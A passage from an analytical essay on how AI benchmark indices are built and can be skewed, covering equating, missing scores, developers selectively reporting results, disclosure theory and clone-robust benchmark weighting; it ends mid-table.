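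AA-Briefcase produces Elo scores, which Epoch AI would leave out. Artificial Analysis converts them by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so an Elo score of 1,000 becomes 25%. It also freezes each model's Elo score when the model enters the index, because the score would otherwise change as new models were added.

A developer can't influence this index by withholding results, because Artificial Analysis runs every model under the same conditions. The AutomationBench tasks are also private, which makes it harder to train for them. But Artificial Analysis chooses which evaluations count towards the index, and it leaves out more than a dozen others that it runs, including two on health and one on legal work.

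The suite also changes over time. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 averaged ten benchmarks and replaced three that the best models had largely mastered. With a plain weighted average, replacing an easy test with a hard one lowers every model's score, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. The main advantage of equating is that it avoids this problem. The Epoch index estimates how difficult a new benchmark is and adjusts for it, so adding a hard one doesn't lower every model's score.

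The two approaches can also rank the top models differently. In September 2026, Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch index with 166, to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. In OpenAI's own release table that month, Astra was behind Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index. These results could both be right, because the indices cover different tests and weight them differently. But a developer who can choose between two respectable indices still has some room for selective reporting.

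### Working with single items

The Epoch index uses only a model's overall score on each benchmark. Its equation comes from item response theory, a family of methods that normally uses the answers to individual questions and gives each question its own difficulty and discrimination. Ho and colleagues would have liked to do this, but many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions. They acknowledge that if someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, their method would in effect give it double weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Clones cause the same problem. The split wouldn't affect a method that uses the answers to individual questions.

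However, item-level methods bring back the flaw of the pooled index. In the simplest version, all items discriminate equally well, so if two models have answered the same items, the one with more correct answers always gets the higher ability estimate, however hard the items it got right were. Model A from the first table would again rank above model B because of its 281 extra correct answers on MMLU. Letting items differ in discrimination would help only if the GPQA Diamond questions discriminated far better than those in MMLU. Neither counting benchmarks nor counting items is neutral, because the index depends on how people divided the questions into benchmarks in the first case and on how many questions they wrote in the second.

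### What would the census method do with benchmark items?

No published study seems to have applied a diffusion map, the method behind the census index, to a matrix of models and benchmark items. The closest study is probably *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), which places 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, on one map. It first estimates how able each model is and how easy each item is. The distances on the map then account for what these estimates miss, so a model does better than they predict on items close to it. Two models with similar accuracy can be in different places because they succeed on different items. The census method has no separate estimate of ability, so it would have to derive ability from the distances.

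*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) takes a broadly similar approach, but it describes each model by the probabilities the model assigns to a set of texts, not by its benchmark answers.

The input to a diffusion map would be a row of ones and zeros for each model, marking right and wrong answers. Standardising the columns would give more weight to items that few models pass. If half of all models pass an item, a disagreement between two models adds 4 to their squared distance, but if only 1% pass it, a disagreement adds about 101. A model that gets a few items right that very few models pass would therefore probably look unlike all the others. Some of those items may be extremely hard, but others may have a wrong answer key that the model happened to match.

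The next step links each model to the nine most similar models. Many models are adapted from the same original and probably share many of its mistakes, so they would link mostly to each other. The first eigenvectors might therefore pick out families of models, much as they picked out colleges, prisons and military bases in US census data. In that case, someone would have to look through the later eigenvectors for something that resembles capability.

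A developer could disrupt the network by accident. If it released ten nearly identical versions of a model, each version's nine strongest links would be to the other nine versions. Unless one of them was among an outside model's nearest neighbours, the group would be cut off from the network, and the index could not rank those versions against other models.

Missing scores would be a bigger obstacle. In the data of Ho and colleagues, the average model has scores for about seven of 38 benchmarks. If these were spread at random, two models would share only one or two benchmarks, and the distance between them would depend mostly on which ones they shared. Equating works better with missing scores because it doesn't compare models directly and needs only a chain of shared benchmarks to link them.

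A diffusion map is therefore practical only where someone has run every model on the same items, as in the BBH data. Even there, it would ignore the fact that a correct answer is better than a wrong one. With census data, nobody can say in advance whether a high value in a given column means more or less deprivation, so it makes sense to infer the pattern from the data. The equating model uses the known direction of benchmark scores, so a higher score always raises a model's ability as long as the difficulties and slopes stay the same. In a diffusion map, an extra correct answer could make a model more similar to a weaker group and lower its position, and its developer could reasonably object.

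The diffusion map might still be worth trying on a complete matrix, to see whether it finds curved patterns that simpler methods miss. Principal component analysis is the obvious comparison, since it found a general capability factor in the 77 downloadable models and did about as well as the diffusion map in Bristol.

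## What happens to the index when developers withhold poor results?

Equating can compare models tested on different benchmarks. It minimises the gaps between actual and predicted scores, so a missing score has no effect on the fit. In effect, this assumes that the missing score would have been about as good as the model's other results suggest. That is fair if nobody ran the test, but it favours the developer if they ran it and hid a poor result.

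Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data, and *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to tables of AI test results. Data are missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to the scores or the models, as when a connection fails. They are missing at random if the gaps depend only on information in the table. For example, a model from 2023 may lack a score on a 2026 benchmark because of its age, but its other scores still show roughly how capable it is. Data are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the missing score itself.

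Equating works well for the first two kinds. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times and refitted their model each time. The median estimate of yearly progress was 0.54 units, almost the same as the 0.55 from all the data. This doesn't show how well equating handles selective reporting, because developers don't drop benchmarks at random.

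### How much can a developer gain by staying silent?

Suppose a developer runs ten equally hard benchmarks. Each gives a slightly different estimate of the model's ability, because the model is better at some things than others and because of luck. Assume these estimates follow a bell curve around the true ability, with a standard deviation of 0.3 units.

The figure of 0.3 is assumed but plausible. Scores predicted by Ho and colleagues' equation are typically off by about ten percentage points. For a model that scores around 50%, that error corresponds to 0.2 units of ability on a benchmark with a slope of 2, and to 0.4 units on one with a slope of 1.

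In a sample of ten from a bell curve, the four highest values are on average 1.54, 1.00, 0.66 and 0.38 standard deviations above the mean. Their average is 0.89. If the developer publishes only its best four results, the index will therefore overestimate the model by

0.89 × 0.3 = 0.27 units

That is about half a year of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured in 2025, and enough to move a model from tenth place to first in their data, even if every reported score is accurate.

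Now suppose that outsiders run ten other benchmarks and publish all the results. These have no bias on average, so with equal weights the overestimate falls to

(4 × 0.27 + 10 × 0) / 14 = 0.08 units

The gain also depends on how many benchmarks the developer ran, which outsiders usually don't know:

| Benchmarks the developer ran | Overestimate from publishing the best four | Equivalent progress | Overestimate with ten independent results added |
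| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 3 months | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 6 months | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 9 months | 0.11 |

If every developer withheld poor results to the same degree, the rankings would be much less distorted. The published scores on each benchmark would all be too high, so the index would rate the benchmarks as easier than they are, and most of the inflation would cancel out. A developer that published all ten results would be hurt most, because its model would look half a year behind rivals that were no better.

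Selective reporting also favours models with uneven results. If a model's results had a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 0.3, publishing the best four of ten would add 0.54 units to its score. Such a model could be 0.2 units worse than a steadier rival and still look better. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018) describes how, more generally, people who can show good outcomes and stay silent about bad ones favour riskier projects, even when the expected return is lower. A challenger who wants to publish the bad outcomes creates the opposite incentive, and the distortion disappears if both sides have equal access to the results.

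Lin and Lin tested how much selective reporting distorts a whole ranking. They used scores from BIG-bench, an older collection of language tasks, where 30 model configurations had results on almost all of 143 tasks. They hid some of the scores, fitted their index to the rest and measured how many places models moved, on average, from their positions in the full ranking. In one version, they hid scores at random. In another, they hid mostly low scores. When drawing the scores to keep, they gave a score one standard deviation above the task's average about seven times the weight of an average score.

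| Scores kept | Average move, random hiding | Average move, mostly low scores hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 3.7 places | 5.0 places |
| 50% | 2.2 places | 3.9 places |
| 75% | 1.3 places | 3.4 places |

Hiding a quarter of the scores, mostly low ones, disturbed the ranking almost as much as hiding three quarters at random. A matrix that is 75% full can therefore still give an unreliable ranking if the gaps are selective.

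Unlike in the ten-benchmark example, Lin and Lin hid scores that were low compared with other models' scores, so weak models lost the most data. A developer that hides its model's weak subjects leaves a different pattern of missing scores. Lin and Lin also note that they can't tell from published scores alone how selectively real developers report.

### Epoch AI's answer

In its FAQ for the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI acknowledges that developers might release only their best scores and that an index built only from their reports could be biased. It therefore runs benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards. Epoch AI says these sources reduce the effect of cherry-picking because they report results "regardless of outcome".

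Independent results reduce the bias from withheld scores but don't remove it. The remaining bias depends on which benchmarks still use developers' figures. Epoch AI uses them for 14 of its 59 benchmarks, and all but one of these are old tests of language, knowledge, reasoning or school mathematics. Today's best models get nearly full marks on most of them, and scores near 100% have little weight in the index, so a leading developer would gain almost nothing by choosing which of these scores to report. Selective reporting could still distort the estimates for older and weaker models, which depend more on these tests.

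Cybench, a 2024 benchmark that tests how well models solve hacking exercises, is the exception. It isn't obvious whether a developer would want to bias its score up or down, because a high score may impress customers but also worry regulators.

A developer who knows Epoch AI's rule can still train for the benchmarks that Epoch AI runs, which no publication policy prevents. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models (models anyone can download) do this more aggressively, so the index may understate how far behind these models are. The developer can also influence which version of a model outsiders test. Chatbot Arena was an independent leaderboard, but Meta tried out 27 private versions there and could choose which result became public. (The Epoch index doesn't include such leaderboards.) The important condition is that someone other than the developer decides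 to publish the score before seeing it.

Independent testers could also reduce the bias further by choosing benchmarks whose results the developer left out. In the ten-benchmark example, ten results on other benchmarks leave an overestimate of 0.08 units. If testers instead ran the six benchmarks that the developer left out, and got the same scores as the developer did, the bias would disappear.

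### Should the index drop developers' scores?

Epoch AI could also exclude all figures that developers report. A developer would then gain nothing by withholding results, but the index would lose any real information in the published ones.

In the ten-benchmark example, an estimate based on ten independent results and the developer's best four has a typical error of 0.108 units, counting both bias and luck. Dropping the developer's four reduces the error slightly, to 0.095. With only two independent results, the error is about 0.21 either way. With only one, it is better to keep the developer's results, because a single score is so unreliable.

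Excluding developers' own scores makes the index less precise for honest developers. If the developer had published all ten of its results, the index would have 20 unbiased scores and a typical error of 0.067 units. Dropping the developer's ten raises that error to 0.095. The exclusion hurts small developers more, since outsiders may never test their models, and a model with no independent scores would drop out of the index.

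Dropping developers' scores is still the remedy that a well-informed developer would find hardest to exploit, at least for large companies whose models are widely tested. Its weak point is the definition of an independent source. A developer could pay a contractor to run 20 benchmarks and publish the best four, and these would count as outside results unless the index maker checked who had decided what to publish. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that about half of the scores in their matrix came from sources other than the model's developer, but such a source can also be a rival's release announcement, where the rival chooses which scores to include.

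A softer version keeps the developers' scores and uses the independent ones to check them. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) proposed something similar for machine-learning research, with a second set of results to verify the reported ones. In the example, the developer's four results would exceed the ten independent ones by 0.27 units on average. Chance produces differences with a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the gap for one model is 1.5 standard deviations, too small to support an accusation. If four models from the same developer each showed this gap, the average gap would be about three standard deviations. But the models might all have the same strengths, which would make the four gaps weaker evidence than they seem.

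### Estimating what the developer left out

Other remedies estimate the missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos do this with a method called BenchPress. They found that two numbers per model account for most of the pattern in their matrix of scores, so a few known scores are enough to predict the others. When they hid published scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 percentage points.

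This is a good result for a method meant to save the cost of running tests. It doesn't show that the method can recover scores that developers chose to hide, because the test used only published scores. If developers publish their better results, BenchPress learns to predict scores like those. In the ten-benchmark example, filling the six gaps with predictions from the best four would give ten scores that are all about 0.27 units too high. The bias would be the same as before, but the complete row would look more trustworthy. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that the gaps aren't random and that developers' scores may be optimistic.

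A better approach would model the decision to publish. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) does this for papers that report how accurately a machine-learning system classifies data. It assumes that readers see only the accuracies above some threshold. Results from small datasets vary more, so this selection should inflate them most. Comparing studies of different sizes therefore helps to reveal the true accuracy. The same comparison across AI benchmarks with different numbers of items would probably miss most of the selection, because much of the variation in a model's results comes from real strengths and weaknesses, and that variation doesn't shrink as a benchmark gets longer.

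Economists have a more general method, which James Heckman published in 1979. It uses one equation for the outcome and another for whether anyone gets to see it. For benchmark results, this gives

average published result = average of all results + *ρσλ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the results. The quantity *λ* grows as publication becomes less likely, and is 0.97 for a developer that publishes 40% of its results. The correlation *ρ* measures how closely the decision to publish follows the result, after allowing for everything else in the data. If developers always publish their best results, *ρ* is 1 and the correction is 0.97 × 0.3 = 0.29 units, close to the 0.27 in the example. The correction is half as large if *ρ* is 0.5, and zero if developers ignore the results when deciding whether to publish.

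The correction therefore depends on estimating *ρ*, and the published scores contain little information about it. To estimate it reliably, researchers need an instrument, something that affects whether a result appears but not the result itself. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, used simulated data to test how much an instrument matters. Each method was meant to give ranges that contained the true outcome 90% of the time. Where data were often missing, the ranges from a standard method contained it 64.4% of the time. Heckman's correction raised this to 88.9% with an instrument but lowered it to 40.3% without one.

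Howe also tried the common alternative of giving more weight to the kinds of cases that rarely appear in the data. Even when Howe used the exact probability that each case would appear, the ranges contained the truth only 43.1% of the time. Giving the few visible results extra weight can't help if those results are unusually good for their kind. An index maker who counted rarely reported benchmarks more heavily would have the same problem.

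Howe then applied Heckman's method to real benchmark results from Papers with Code, a website that collected scores from research papers. In 8 of 13 analyses, the estimate of *ρ* went to its limit of 1 or −1, a typical sign that the data can't determine it. The other estimates differed even in sign. For two related image benchmarks, the estimate was 0.87, which suggests that researchers reported their better results. For machine translation, it was −0.90, which would mean that they preferred to report their worse ones.

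Howe suggests page limits and dataset release dates as possible instruments. A benchmark that came out a week after a model can't be in the model's announcement, whatever the score would have been. But newer benchmarks tend to differ in subject and difficulty, and correcting for that would require further assumptions.

Even a good estimate of how much developers withhold could fail once developers knew about it. Suppose the index maker learned from past releases that developers publish four of every ten results, and subtracted 0.27 units from every developer's score to correct for this. A developer that ran 20 benchmarks would still score 0.13 units too high, and one that published everything would lose 0.27 units despite withholding nothing.

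### When does suspicion make developers publish?

The remedies so far try to infer the withheld results. It may be easier to discourage developers from withholding them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, developed the economic theory behind this approach. Both papers assume that sellers can stay silent or be vague but can't lie.

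Grossman's example is a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. If the label is blank, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have written "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", the box must hold exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Because buyers are this suspicious, the seller has no reason to hide anything.

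The same reasoning works for several developers and one benchmark. Suppose five developers' models scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and readers know that these are the possible scores. If all five developers stay silent, readers will assume each model scored the average, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 do better by publishing. The average of the remaining three is 30, so the developer with 50 publishes. That leaves an average of 20, so the developer with 30 publishes too. Only the worst result stays hidden, and readers can work out that it is 10. Economists call this process unravelling.

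Milgrom also analysed a seller who has many pieces of evidence but can present only a few, which is close to the situation of a developer with a short results table. In equilibrium, the seller shows the best ones, but buyers aren't fooled, because they know how many pieces there were and assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. In the ten-benchmark example, readers who knew that the developer had picked four results out of ten could subtract 0.27 units and be right on average. Readers usually don't know how many results an AI developer had to choose from. Milgrom suggested that a seller might hide information more successfully when buyers don't know the number of pieces, but left that case for others to study.

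### Counting gaps against the model

An index maker could do as the suspicious buyer does and fill each gap with a low score. The score chosen can greatly affect the index. Model A from the first section scored 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40 on six benchmarks, a true average of 65. The table shows its index value under three rules for filling the gaps if its developer publishes only its best results.

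| Results published | Gaps ignored | Gaps filled with the lowest published score | Gaps filled with zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best one | 90 | 90 | 15 |
| Best two | 85 | 81.7 | 28.3 |
| Best three | 80 | 75 | 40 |
| Best four | 75 | 70 | 50 |
| Best five | 70 | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| All six | 65 | 65 | 65 |

If an index fills gaps with the lowest published score, a developer who knows the rule will publish only one excellent result, such as a 90, and get an index of 90. The buyers in Milgrom's model avoid this problem because they expect a fixed number of results and assume the worst about any that are missing. An index would similarly need to set a minimum number of results.

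If missing results count as zero, every additional result raises the model's index value, so the developer publishes all six. In general, a developer will withhold exactly the results that are below the score used to fill gaps. If that score were 50, model A's developer would hide only the 40 and get 66.7, which is a small distortion. A moderately low score would prevent most of the selection without treating every missing result as a complete failure.

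The rule also lets developers lower their rivals' scores. When a developer publishes a new benchmark with a score for its own model, every rival loses points until somebody tests its model on that benchmark. If the index accepts all benchmarks, a large company could do this every month, and smaller rivals would have to keep paying for tests they didn't choose.

### Innocent gaps

Unravelling depends on readers knowing that a developer has withheld a result. If some developers never ran the test, a developer that withholds a poor result can pass as one of them.

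Suppose that scores are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and that a share *q* of developers never ran the benchmark. Readers can't tell these developers from the ones who are hiding a result. A developer will publish if its score is better than what readers assume about silent models, and in equilibrium that assumption has to equal the real average of the silent models. The two conditions together give

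threshold = 100 × √*q* / (1 + √*q*)

If 1% of developers never ran the test, those who did hide scores below 9. This threshold rises to 24 if 10% never ran it, and to 41 if half never did. At 90%, it is 49, just below the average of 50. Readers then have hardly any reason to mark down a model with no reported score, and nearly half of the developers who have a result will hide it.

Real score matrices are probably nearer to the last case. About 90% of the cells in Lin and Lin's collection are empty, and cost, age and irrelevance explain many of the gaps. An index that filled them all with zeros would mostly measure how many benchmarks each developer had run. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* raises this objection for countries and subjects with few independent testers, and warns that funders who treat a missing result as a missing ability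 will overlook real progress there. It therefore doesn't conclude that Indian models are weak in areas where it found no results.

Strong developers sometimes withhold results too. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2005) points out that announcing good news can look too eager when mediocre senders can also have good news. The paper's example is academics who call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings. A leading AI company may leave out its MMLU score for a similar reason, and in that case filling the gap with a low score would be badly wrong. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) adds that a firm may stay silent because it doesn't know what its audience wants. A developer whose model scores high on hacking ability could be in that position.

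Experience in other markets also suggests that buyers' suspicion alone isn't enough to make sellers disclose unfavourable information. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of markets for AI systems, notes that unravelling is often incomplete. Sellers of healthy food tend to publish nutrition facts, while sellers of unhealthy food often don't, and mandatory labels have changed what people buy. If buyers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled food, the labels would have made little difference.

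Treating a missing result as suspicious should therefore work best for a short list of benchmarks that every serious developer can be expected to run, since developers rarely have an innocent reason to omit one of those. This conflicts with including all results in the index, because each obscure or expensive benchmark adds more results that are missing for innocent reasons, which makes it easier for developers to withhold poor ones unnoticed.

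### Giving a range instead of a number

An index maker can avoid guessing the missing scores by reporting the lowest and highest averages they would allow. If model A's developer publishes 90, 80 and 70, and the other three scores could be anything from 0 to 100, the true average is between 40 and 90. For model B, with three published scores of 65 and three missing, the range is 32.5 to 82.5. The ranges overlap, so the index can't be used to rank the models, which is the right result here because both true averages are 65.

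A developer can't exploit such a range by withholding results, because the range always contains the true average as long as the published scores are correct. But the range can be too wide to be useful. If a model averages 70 out of 100 on the 10% of benchmarks that have scores, its average across all of them could be anywhere from 7 to 97. With 80% of the scores, the range would be 56 to 76, narrow enough to separate some models. The index maker could lower the top of the range by assuming that no missing score is better than the worst published one, but that assumption fails when scores are missing for reasons unrelated to poor results.

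Buyers will still want to rank the models, so they may reduce each range to a single number again. If they compare the lower ends, they count each missing result as zero, and if they compare the midpoints, they count it as 50.

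## Does a larger pool rank models better, and can repeated benchmarks tilt it?

Each benchmark added to the pool provides evidence about the models, but it also changes how much each subject counts. Suppose an index averages two benchmarks, one for coding and one for mathematics. Model A scores 80 in coding and 50 in mathematics, and model B scores 60 and 75. Someone then adds clones of the coding benchmark, which repeat or nearly repeat it, and both models score the same on the clones as on the original.

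| Pool | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding and mathematics | 65 | 67.5 |
| One clone of coding added | 70 | 65 |
| Two clones of coding added | 72.5 | 63.75 |
| Two clones added, all three coding benchmarks share one weight | 65 | 67.5 |

Adding one clone puts A ahead, although it adds no new information about either model. It only raises coding's share of the index from a half to two thirds, and the second clone raises it to three quarters. If the three coding benchmarks share one weight, so that each counts a third as much as the mathematics benchmark, B leads again by the original 2.5 points. As noted earlier, equating doesn't prevent clones from tilting the index.

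Clones can enter a pool without anyone trying to cheat. The OpenVLM Leaderboard, which ranks models that can read images, averages eight benchmarks. Lin and Lin point out that one of them, MMStar, takes 345 of its 1,500 items from another, MathVista. In their own pool, 79 of the 148 benchmarks are closely related to at least one other. RULER, a test of long documents, appears six times, once for each document length it scores separately. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) describes a milder case among 12 benchmarks for AI that deals with the physical world. Two of them measure pointing and one measures spatial reasoning from video, so an equal-weight average unintentionally counts pointing twice as much as spatial reasoning from video.

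A second coding benchmark with new questions is more useful than an exact copy of the first, because it reduces the effect of luck on the coding score. Lin and Lin simulated an index of eight abilities, each with one noisy test and a weight of 1/8 that stayed fixed when tests were added. Adding four exact copies of one test left the index's error unchanged. Adding four new tests of the same ability cut the squared error by 10%, because averaging five tests reduced that ability's contribution to a fifth of its original size, lowering the total from 8 units to 7.2. Ideally, an index would use every score in this way, without letting extra tests of a subject increase that subject's weight.

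### How much does a larger pool add?

Lin and Lin tested whether their full pool ranks models better than a curated suite, for which they used ten benchmarks from an older version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. They hid some benchmarks, along with all related ones, and built two indices for the same models, one from the rest of the suite and one from the rest of the full pool. They then checked which index came closer to the hidden benchmarks' rankings.

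The index from the suite had an average rank correlation of 0.804 with the hidden benchmarks, and the index from the full pool had 0.839, a gain of 0.035 (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.052). This test used 50 hidden benchmarks and only models with at least three scores from the suite. A looser version with 120 hidden benchmarks gave almost the same gain, 0.036. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a gain of this size means the full-pool index agrees with a hidden benchmark on the order of about two more pairs of models in every hundred.

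The method of combining the scores also mattered. A plain average of standardised scores improved by only 0.008 with the full pool, which could be chance. Principal component analysis, with missing scores replaced by the benchmark's average, got slightly worse (from 0.772 to 0.752).

The evidence for the full pool also weakens once inconsistent test procedures are out of the way. Lin and Lin removed the 38 benchmarks on which developers may have used different versions or settings. The gain fell to 0.024 on the 66 hidden benchmarks that remained, and it was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons (p = 0.61). They also compared all four combinations on the same models and the same 66 hidden benchmarks:

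| Benchmarks used | Suite | Full pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the screen | 0.743 | 0.794 |
| After the screen | 0.791 | 0.815 |

The five benchmarks left in the suite after screening did almost as well as the whole unscreened pool. Lin and Lin caution that the screen changed several things at once, and the hidden benchmarks had passed it too, which may favour the screened suite. Still, an index maker with limited time might do better to check the procedures behind a few benchmarks than to collect a hundred more.

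Adding tasks also brings diminishing returns. On the nearly complete BIG-bench data, an index of ten tasks had a correlation of 0.166 with hidden tasks. Increasing the index from ten tasks to 25 added 0.035, increasing it to 50 added another 0.028, and using all the rest added 0.019. Ten tasks spread across different subjects beat ten random ones by 0.042, slightly more than the gain from adding 15 tasks.

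Buyers often have to choose between recent models of similar strength, which are harder to rank. Lin and Lin looked at such pairs in Artificial Analysis's data from November 2026. An equal-weight index of four benchmarks agreed with a hidden benchmark on 68.6% of the pairs, and an equal-weight index of eight agreed on 70.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Real pools have many gaps, which can reduce accuracy far more than a larger pool improves it. Lin and Lin deleted scores from the BIG-bench data to match the pattern of gaps in their developer-reported scores. The correlation with hidden tasks fell from 0.230 to 0.084. The lower figure is about half the correlation achieved with the ten complete tasks, although the two tests used slightly different sets of models and tasks.

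The average model in the developer-reported collection has about 15 scores, but different models have scores on different benchmarks. The deletions were made regardless of whether a score was good or bad, so the bias from withheld poor results would come on top of this loss. For ranking models, a small suite run on every model may therefore be better than a much larger pool with many missing scores.

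### Six scores that behave like two

Extra benchmarks add little partly because many of them rank models in nearly the same way. Sha and Zhao measured this overlap on the leaderboard of six benchmarks and 4,576 models. They applied principal component analysis and used each component's share of the total variation to calculate what they call the effective dimensionality:

effective dimensionality = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*₆²)

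Here *p*₁ is the share of the largest component, *p*₂ the share of the next largest, and so on. The result would be 6 if all six shares were equal and 1 if one component accounted for everything. On the leaderboard, the largest component accounts for 75.6% and the result is 1.66, close to the 1.71 it would be if the other five split the rest equally. The six scores therefore carry about as much separate information as two unrelated scores would.

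BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a knowledge exam, overlap most clearly, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changes the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing the instruction-following benchmark IFEval changes it by 0.30. An equal-weight average gives each of the three benchmarks a sixth of the weight, so BBH and MMLU-Pro together make up a third of the index even though they rank models almost identically.

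First place on this leaderboard therefore changes easily with the benchmark weights. The leader changed under 38% of random weightings, and that share rose to 63% when Sha and Zhao allowed very uneven weights. In the 38% case, 23 different models came first at least once. The leader under equal weights ranks 441st on MATH, the leaderboard's mathematics benchmark.

Sha and Zhao also searched for the four benchmarks that best reproduce the full ranking. The best set orders about 97% of model pairs the same way as all six benchmarks do, and the worst set about 88%. The best set includes both BBH and MMLU-Pro, which seems redundant because the two rank models similarly. It probably includes both because the full ranking counts their shared ordering twice, and a smaller set has to do the same to match it. Agreement with an existing index is therefore weak evidence that a set of benchmarks is well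 chosen.

### How can similar benchmarks share weight?

An index maker can split one weight between two identical benchmarks, but benchmarks that are only similar are harder to weight. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) ask the index maker to first choose a distance, which measures how different any two benchmarks are. They then propose five axioms for the weights.

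| Axiom | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Positivity | Every benchmark has some weight. |
| Symmetry | Benchmarks in interchangeable positions have equal weights. For example, all weights are equal if all benchmarks are equally far apart. |
| Clone fairness | Two nearly identical benchmarks have nearly equal weights. |
| Continuity | A small change to a benchmark, such as a few extra questions, changes the weights only slightly. |
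| Locality | A new clone hardly affects the weights of benchmarks far away from it. |

Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that a natural further requirement, that a group of clones keep the same total weight when another clone joins, conflicts with the other axioms. Suppose a pool contains three near-clones and one unrelated benchmark, which gets half the weight. If the three clones are equally far apart, each gets a sixth. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count as a pair and get an eighth each, while the third gets a quarter. All three are nearly identical, so under this requirement a tiny difference in distance would decide whether a benchmark gets an eighth or a quarter. The locality axiom avoids this because it protects distant benchmarks without fixing the group's exact total.

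Their method for meeting all five axioms treats benchmarks as points in space and centres a ball of the same size on each. Where balls overlap, the shared volume is divided equally among their benchmarks. A benchmark's weight is its share of the total volume the balls cover.

On a line, a ball with radius 1 is a stretch of length 2, so a benchmark with no neighbours gets 2 votes. Suppose two coding benchmarks are 0.5 apart and the mathematics benchmark is far away. The two coding stretches overlap by 1.5. Each coding benchmark gets 0.5 votes from the part only it covers and 0.75 from its half of the overlap, for a total of 1.25. Together, the coding benchmarks get 2.5 votes, while the mathematics benchmark gets 2.

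If models A and B score the same on both coding benchmarks, their index values are

A: (80 × 2.5 + 50 × 2) / 4.5 = 66.7

B: (60 × 2.5 + 75 × 2) / 4.5 = 66.7

A and B are exactly tied. B would lead if the coding benchmarks were any closer together, and A would lead if they were any further apart. The choice of distance or radius can therefore decide which model wins, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the distance to the index maker.

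One option is to treat benchmarks as similar if they rank models similarly. BBH and MMLU-Pro would then be near-clones, although one tests reasoning and the other knowledge. Someone who cares about both might not want them to share a weight just because today's models tend to be good at both or bad at both.

A distance between benchmarks based on how they rank models also depends on which models are in the data. Sha and Zhao found a rank correlation of −0.64 between MATH and the reasoning benchmark MuSR among 188 well-known models, but about 0.5 among all 4,576 models. A company could therefore change the benchmarks' weights by releasing enough models.

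Another option is to base the weights on how similar the benchmarks' written descriptions are, so that scores can't influence them. But Lin and Lin found almost no connection between how similarly BIG-bench tasks are described and whether they share the same unexpectedly good and bad results (a correlation of 0.014, with a confidence interval that includes zero). Comparing descriptions can catch a benchmark listed twice, but it may miss two differently described benchmarks that provide the same information.

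### What happens when models report different clones?

Lin and Lin chose descriptions. A language model turned each description into a list of numbers, and from these lists they calculated a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of benchmarks. Each benchmark's weight is

weight = 1 / (1 + sum of its similarities to all other benchmarks)

A benchmark with no similarity to the others keeps a weight of 1, and five identical benchmarks get 1/5 each. Two benchmarks with a similarity of 0.5 get 2/3 each, so together they count for 1.33. By this measure, the 148 benchmarks in the pool amount to about 104 distinct ones.

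To test the weights, Lin and Lin took eight benchmarks one at a time, added four exact copies of each and recalculated the ranking of all 354 model configurations. The copies moved a model by an average of 1.95 places under equal weights and 0.63 places under the shared weights. The largest move by any model fell from 73 places to 44, so the protection is far from complete. When the copies had reworded descriptions, the average under the shared weights rose to 0.96.

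The shared weights made almost no difference to accuracy. The correlation with hidden benchmarks was 0.839 with shared weights and 0.840 with equal weights, so the reason to use shared weights is to protect against clones.

That protection failed when few models had scores on the copies. When only a quarter of the models that reported the original benchmark also reported the copies, models moved an average of 0.76 places under the shared weights and 0.68 under equal weights.

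Models A and B show how this can happen. Suppose the pool has three identical coding benchmarks with a weight of 1/3 each and one mathematics benchmark with a weight of 1. A reports all four, so its index value is 65, as it should be. B reports only one of the coding benchmarks, so coding counts for just 1/3 in its average:

(60 × 1/3 + 75 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 71.25

B gains 3.75 points when two redundant scores of 60 are left out. A developer could exploit this by reporting every version of the tests its model does well on and only one version of each of the others.

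No fixed set of weights can prevent this. The original benchmark must have its full weight when a model has reported results only on the original, but the weights of the original and the copy must add up to that same amount when the model has results on both. Both conditions can hold only if the copy has a weight of zero.

Lin and Lin therefore set the weights separately for each model and count similarities only among the benchmarks that the model reports. B's single coding score then has a weight of 1, and B's index value returns to 67.5. The table shows the average number of places models moved after the copies were added to the pool.

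| Models with scores on the copies | Equal weights | Shared weights, same for all models | Shared weights, set for each model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
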